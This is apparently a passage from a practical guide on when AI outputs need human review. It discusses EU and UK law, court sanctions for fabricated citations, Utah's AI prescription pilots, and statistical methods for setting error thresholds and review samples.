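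The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the reasoning may apply more widely. Suppose a model summarises each instalment application and recommends an answer, and the shop's employee nearly always follows it. A court could then treat the recommendation as the legal decision, even though an employee entered the answer.

The court did not say how often a person must overrule the system, and any figure would be hard to defend. If 3% of a model's recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will overturn 27 of every 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers who catch 10% will overturn three. A low overturn rate could therefore mean careless reviewers or a good model. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would give much better evidence that their involvement is real.

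In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR amendments were still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026), so companies should plan around the existing text.

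### The United Kingdom's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

In return, a company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

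The British approach costs far less than reviewing every decision, but it depends on people asking for a review. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applications, 30 of them wrongly, and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a person to review the decision. An employee then checks 50 cases. If wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, those 50 cases will include only one or two of the 30 errors. In practice they probably ask more often, but even if half of them did, 15 errors would go uncorrected. An applicant who can't tell that the model misread a payslip has no particular reason to ask for a review.

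### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses, including screening job applications, grading students, scoring people's credit, and deciding on public benefits. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. Answering the shop's customer emails isn't on the list, but ranking applicants for a job in its warehouse is.

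Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

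None of this creates a general duty to read every output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results over days or weeks and change the system. Sample checks are a form of systemic oversight. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 of the Act does require individual checks, and generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The article has no equivalent rule for rejected job applications. An employer who wants to send rejections that no one has reviewed faces more legal risk from Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

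The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

### Text for the public

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes a separate duty, which has applied since August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the text and the text has also undergone human review or editorial control.

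Article 50's labelling rule covers a city's leaflet about vaccinations but almost certainly not a description of a jumper. The city may publish the leaflet without review if it carries the label, but must have it reviewed to leave the label off. The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so a publisher that dislikes the label has a reason to choose the quickest check that might count. Editorial responsibility limits the temptation somewhat, because somebody then has to answer for the text.

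### Lawyers and court filings

A lawyer who signs and files a document under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will. The rule is decades older than language models and doesn't mention them. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that how much a lawyer must check depends on the AI tool and the task, but that lawyers remain responsible for the work.

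State courts have similar rules. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He wrote a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors, but he did not read the final version before filing it. The court wrote that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

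The lawyer had in effect used LLM judges in place of a human reviewer, and they missed nearly all the errors. The opposing party's lawyers did too. The court refused to award that party its legal fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't reported the fabricated citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court.

### Whether such rules work

Rules that require a person make most sense when the organization that saves money by automating is not the one harmed by errors. For example, a clinic might save a translator's fee, but a patient could take the wrong dose because of a mistranslation. When the law requires a person, no one has to put a price on the patient's injury to decide whether to automate.

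Accountability and the ability to contest a decision would matter even if the model were as accurate as a person. A signature identifies somebody whom a court can fine and a client can sue. A rejected loan applicant may have information that the model lacks, for instance that the unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name, and needs to reach a person who can act on it. The applicant's need supports a right to be heard more than it supports human review of every output, and UK law takes roughly this approach.

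Critics accept much of this but doubt that the required reviewer will do what lawmakers expect. Reviewers in experiments often miss a machine's errors, and Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies call for, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

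A rule can also stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The Section 1557 regulation dates from May 2024, and machine translation has improved a good deal since. If a clinic cannot afford to have its leaflets reviewed, it may offer fewer in Vietnamese, leaving patients who read only Vietnamese with less information. But the tests in which models matched professional translators did not include medical text, so the case for repeal is weak for now. Regulators can also loosen a requirement in stages as results come in, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

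The rules differ in how easily an organisation can satisfy them with a nominal check. Article 50 is the easiest to satisfy this way, because it requires a review without defining one. Section 1557 specifies who must do the check, but a qualified translator who is short of time may still skim. The lawyer's duty is harder to evade, because a fabricated case is easy to prove once somebody looks it up, and the lawyer who signed the brief is held responsible. Courts can enforce that duty without knowing how long anyone spent reading. A patient harmed by a mistranslated prescription has a much harder time tracing the harm to the translation, so the protection has to come from the check itself.

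## Deciding borderline tasks

The law settles some cases, and testing settles most of the others. If the model answers 99.9% of questions about delivery times correctly and a mistake costs an apology, the shop can send the replies unread. If it gets a third of disputed refunds wrong, an employee has to read them. A task is borderline when the manager has test results and could still reasonably decide either way, usually for one of these reasons:

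- The share of acceptable outputs is close to the minimum the shop needs.
- Nearly all outputs are acceptable, but a rare error could do serious harm.
- The people who rate the outputs disagree about which ones are acceptable.

### Average quality near the standard

Suppose the shop tolerates errors in 3% of unreviewed replies, and an employee finds 30 errors in 1,000 replies about returns. The manager should first check whether this 3% error rate averages easy questions with hard ones.

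| Customer's question | Replies graded | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has my parcel reached you? | 600 | 2 | 0.3% |
| How do I send this back? | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| The item is faulty. What now? | 100 | 22 | 22% |

The shop can send replies about parcels without review and keep reviewing those about faulty items, but only if software can tell the two kinds of question apart before the model answers. The manager should also confirm the result on new emails, because if the shop tests a dozen small groups of emails, one or two may look good by luck.

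Utah's regulators split a task this way in a trial of AI prescription renewals by a company called Doctronic. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so good results with one group no longer count toward lighter review of another.

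The replies about how to send an item back are still borderline. Their observed error rate is 2%, but with only 300 grades the true rate could be almost 4%. The shop needs more grades the closer the true rate is to the 3% tolerance. For a four-in-five chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, it needs roughly 350 grades if the true rate is 1%, 1,600 if it is 2%, and 6,800 if it is 2.5%. Cho and Sun prove that any method needs a minimum number of expert grades, which depends on the gap between the true rate and the tolerance.

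A wrong decision costs little when the error rate is close to the break-even point. If a check costs 36 cents, reviewers catch 60% of errors and an error costs $20, review breaks even at an error rate of 3%. At 2%, reviewing a reply costs 12 cents more than it saves, and at 4%, skipping review loses the same amount. With 3,000 such replies a month, the wrong choice at either rate costs the manager $360 a month. The sensible course is to keep reviewing, record the errors, and set a date for the decision. The shop would have 1,600 more graded replies in about 16 days, though the manager would have to allow for errors the reviewers miss.

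### Rare serious errors

Guessing is much riskier if one error in thousands could injure somebody. As the section on review costs explained, $n$ correct outputs in a row rule out an error rate of $p$ with 95% confidence once the chance of such a run, $(1-p)^n$, is at most 5%. If the checker finds one error, the shop has to count the chance of one error as well as the chance of none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \leq 0.05.$$

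| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one error raises the number of checks needed by almost 60%, from 299 to 473. The shop also has to choose the number before it starts. If it checks 299 replies, finds one error and then extends the sample to 473, it gives the model a second chance to pass. A model with a true error rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

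An error rate of 0.1% is far too high for mistakes that could injure a child. To show that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 replies, the shop would have to check about 30,000 replies, all that it sends in three months, and find none. Finding one in a pilot of 300 would show that the model can make such an error, but not how often, since the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

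The shop can instead narrow the task to keep dangerous cases away from the model. Suppose one email in 500 concerns the safety of a child's product, and a filter sends these emails to an employee. The staff can test the filter on 299 invented safety emails rather than wait for real ones. If it catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such emails, which means that fewer than one in 50,000 of all emails is a safety email that reaches the model. This assumes that the invented emails resemble real ones, which is more likely if the staff adapt old complaints.

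Utah restricts its pilots in the same way. Another company, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose and treat only mild acne, and only with medicines applied to the skin. Its system must stop or hand over the case if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

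### Raters who disagree

Doctronic's first results show that a success rate can depend on which physicians' opinions count. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals.

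The second physician could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first had approved. If the second physicians had reviewed every renewal and objected as often as the first, both would have approved only about 85%. The approval rate for the same recommendations could therefore be 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if only the first physician's counts, or about 85% if both must approve.

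According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests much of the disagreement would remain even if a physician had made the recommendations. But it doesn't show that the recommendations were right, since two physicians who lack the same laboratory result can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation.

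At the shop, two employees could rate the same 100 replies separately and then discuss each one they disagree on. If one of them hadn't seen the order record, the shop should show it to both. If the returns policy is ambiguous, the manager should clarify it and have them rate the replies again. A majority vote can settle matters of taste, such as whether a reply sounds friendly enough. But if experienced employees still can't agree on what a customer is owed, the shop should keep human review, because it has no standard for the model to meet.

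### Breaking ties

When a task is still borderline, the manager can ask whether the shop could undo an error, how soon it would notice, and who would be harmed.

| Task | Can the shop undo an error? | Would it find out soon? | Who bears most of the harm? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size advice for jumpers | Yes, by exchanging the jumper | Yes, customers complain | The shop | Release and sample |
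| Refund offers | Not easily, once the customer has the offer | At the end of the month | The shop | Release small offers, review large ones |
| Replies about whether a warranty has expired | Yes, if it learns of the error | No, the customer gives up | The customer | Review |

If the answers conflict, who bears the harm should usually count most, because the shop's own figures leave out other people's losses. If a warranty reply wrongly tells a customer that their warranty has expired, the customer doesn't make a claim, so the error saves the shop money and produces no complaint. A manager who looked only at costs and complaints would think the replies were excellent.

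Utah's regulators apply similar tests and are less willing to try a clinical use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. They also make the companies bear more of the harm. Utah's agreement with the company Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for medical harm from the AI's outputs.

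### Withdrawing review in stages

An organisation can phase out review by first approving every output before release, then checking every output afterwards, and finally checking only a sample. The Utah pilots of Nolla and Doctronic both follow this pattern. Lund (2026) describes Nolla's terms in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, and most of Doctronic's are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

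| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Whether to issue a first prescription for acne |
| Approval before release | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
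| Sample checks | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Doctronic uses a conversational system in which several AI agents share the work. The company must tell users that it is generative AI, and an LLM judge checks every conversation. Nolla's app uses a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face from five angles, so it must also interpret images. Lund doesn't report what kind of model Nolla uses. Doctronic's results are therefore more relevant to a company that wants to automate text tasks.

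Both tasks become automated in the second stage, because patients receive prescriptions that no physician has read. A weekly check may come after a patient has used the wrong acne cream for several days, which is usually tolerable. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and a few days on the wrong dose could be dangerous. A renewal allows fewer mistakes than a first prescription, but some of them are worse.

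To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Meeting the first two conditions would be only limited evidence of safety. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be about 90%. A hundred patients without a serious adverse event show only that the rate of such events is below 3%, and 500 show that it is below 0.6%. The restriction to mild acne and skin treatments is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the patient numbers.

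Doctronic has advanced slowly. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal, Fierce Healthcare reported. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its application, Doctronic had cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The pilot's 91% agreement measures something slightly different, but the gap is a reason for companies to test the task they plan to automate rather than rely on results from a related one.

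Nolla announced its pilot on 5 October 2026. The pilot's first two stages take at least 12 weeks in total, so it can't reach sample checks before the end of December.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after the state had agreed to it, and in April 2026 asked the state to suspend it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Withdrawing review is meant to do this, but the sample still reviewed may be too small to replace continuous review. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten errors. Reviewing every side effect helps with errors that patients notice, but not with an ineffective cream.

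### When to restore review

Organisations sometimes find out too late that they have automated too much. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Average satisfaction apparently did not reflect the problems that later worried management.

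A shop can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which events will restart human review, and keeping enough trained staff to do it. A new model version should be one such event. TechTarget quotes the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a supplier changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it got at first. To limit the work, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same test emails and have an employee read only the replies that differ in substance.

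New kinds of input are another reason to bring back human review. If the shop starts selling electric blankets, the old tests provide no evidence about replies on overheating. The shop can review those replies and keep sending the ones about jumpers without review.

The shop also needs to decide how many sampled errors should trigger a return to human review. Suppose an employee checks 300 released replies a month and normally finds three errors. If the shop restores review whenever the employee finds eight or more, it will have a false alarm about once in seven years. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the shop has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the rise within a month, but if the rate only doubles, the chance is one in four. The shop could detect smaller changes sooner with a lower trigger or a larger sample.

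A single severe error should be enough to restore human review. In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every case.

### A full example: translated safety notices

Suppose the shop writes 80 safety notices a year in English, telling customers that a product is dangerous and what to do about it. It wants to send a model's Czech and Estonian translations without review. The acceptance standard is that each translation gives the product, the hazard and the instructions correctly.

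Two professional translators for each language grade the model's versions of 120 past notices. In Estonian, both translators reject eight, so Estonian clearly still needs a translator. In Czech, both reject only one, which tells parents to stop using a car seat's cover when the English notice told them to stop using the seat itself. The sentence is fluent, so a Czech reader wouldn't suspect a mistake. With one error in 120, the true error rate could be as high as 3.9%.

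The two Czech translators disagree about six other notices. Four of the disputes are about tone, which the shop ignores. In the other two, the model wrote "should" where the English has "must". The manager adds a rule that instructions must keep their force, and both translators then reject those two notices, bringing the total to three failures in 120.

The shop is choosing between an unread draft and one that a translator has checked. The shop's translation agency made one serious error in the same 120 notices, but even if the model is nearly as good as the agency, a checked draft is probably better than unchecked work from either. A check takes 20 minutes and costs $12, and dropping review of the Czech notices would save at most $960 a year. The translator catches 90% of planted errors. Even if only one notice in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, review would be worthwhile if that error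 cost more than about $133,000, and a serious injury to a child could easily cost more.

The answers to the tie-breaking questions also favor human review. Nobody can undo an injury, a customer who reads a wrong instruction has no reason to report it, and the customer's child bears the harm. More testing won't settle the matter soon, because at 80 notices a year the shop would need 37 years to collect 2,995. The shop also has too few graded notices to set a reliable confidence threshold. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly require review here, but a reviewed notice may not need an AI label.

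The one serious drawback of review is delay. If the shop discovers a fault on Saturday and the translator returns on Monday, parents may use the seat all weekend. The manager therefore splits the notice. A translator prepares the standard sentences once, including "Stop using this product immediately", and software inserts the product name and model number. The shop can send that warning within minutes, without using the language model.

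The model then translates the two or three sentences that describe the particular fault, and the translator checks them before the shop sends the full notice. The check takes five minutes instead of 20, so the Czech reviews cost $240 a year. Later messages that only confirm a refund can go out without review once the shop has tested them, since a customer who doesn't get the money will complain.
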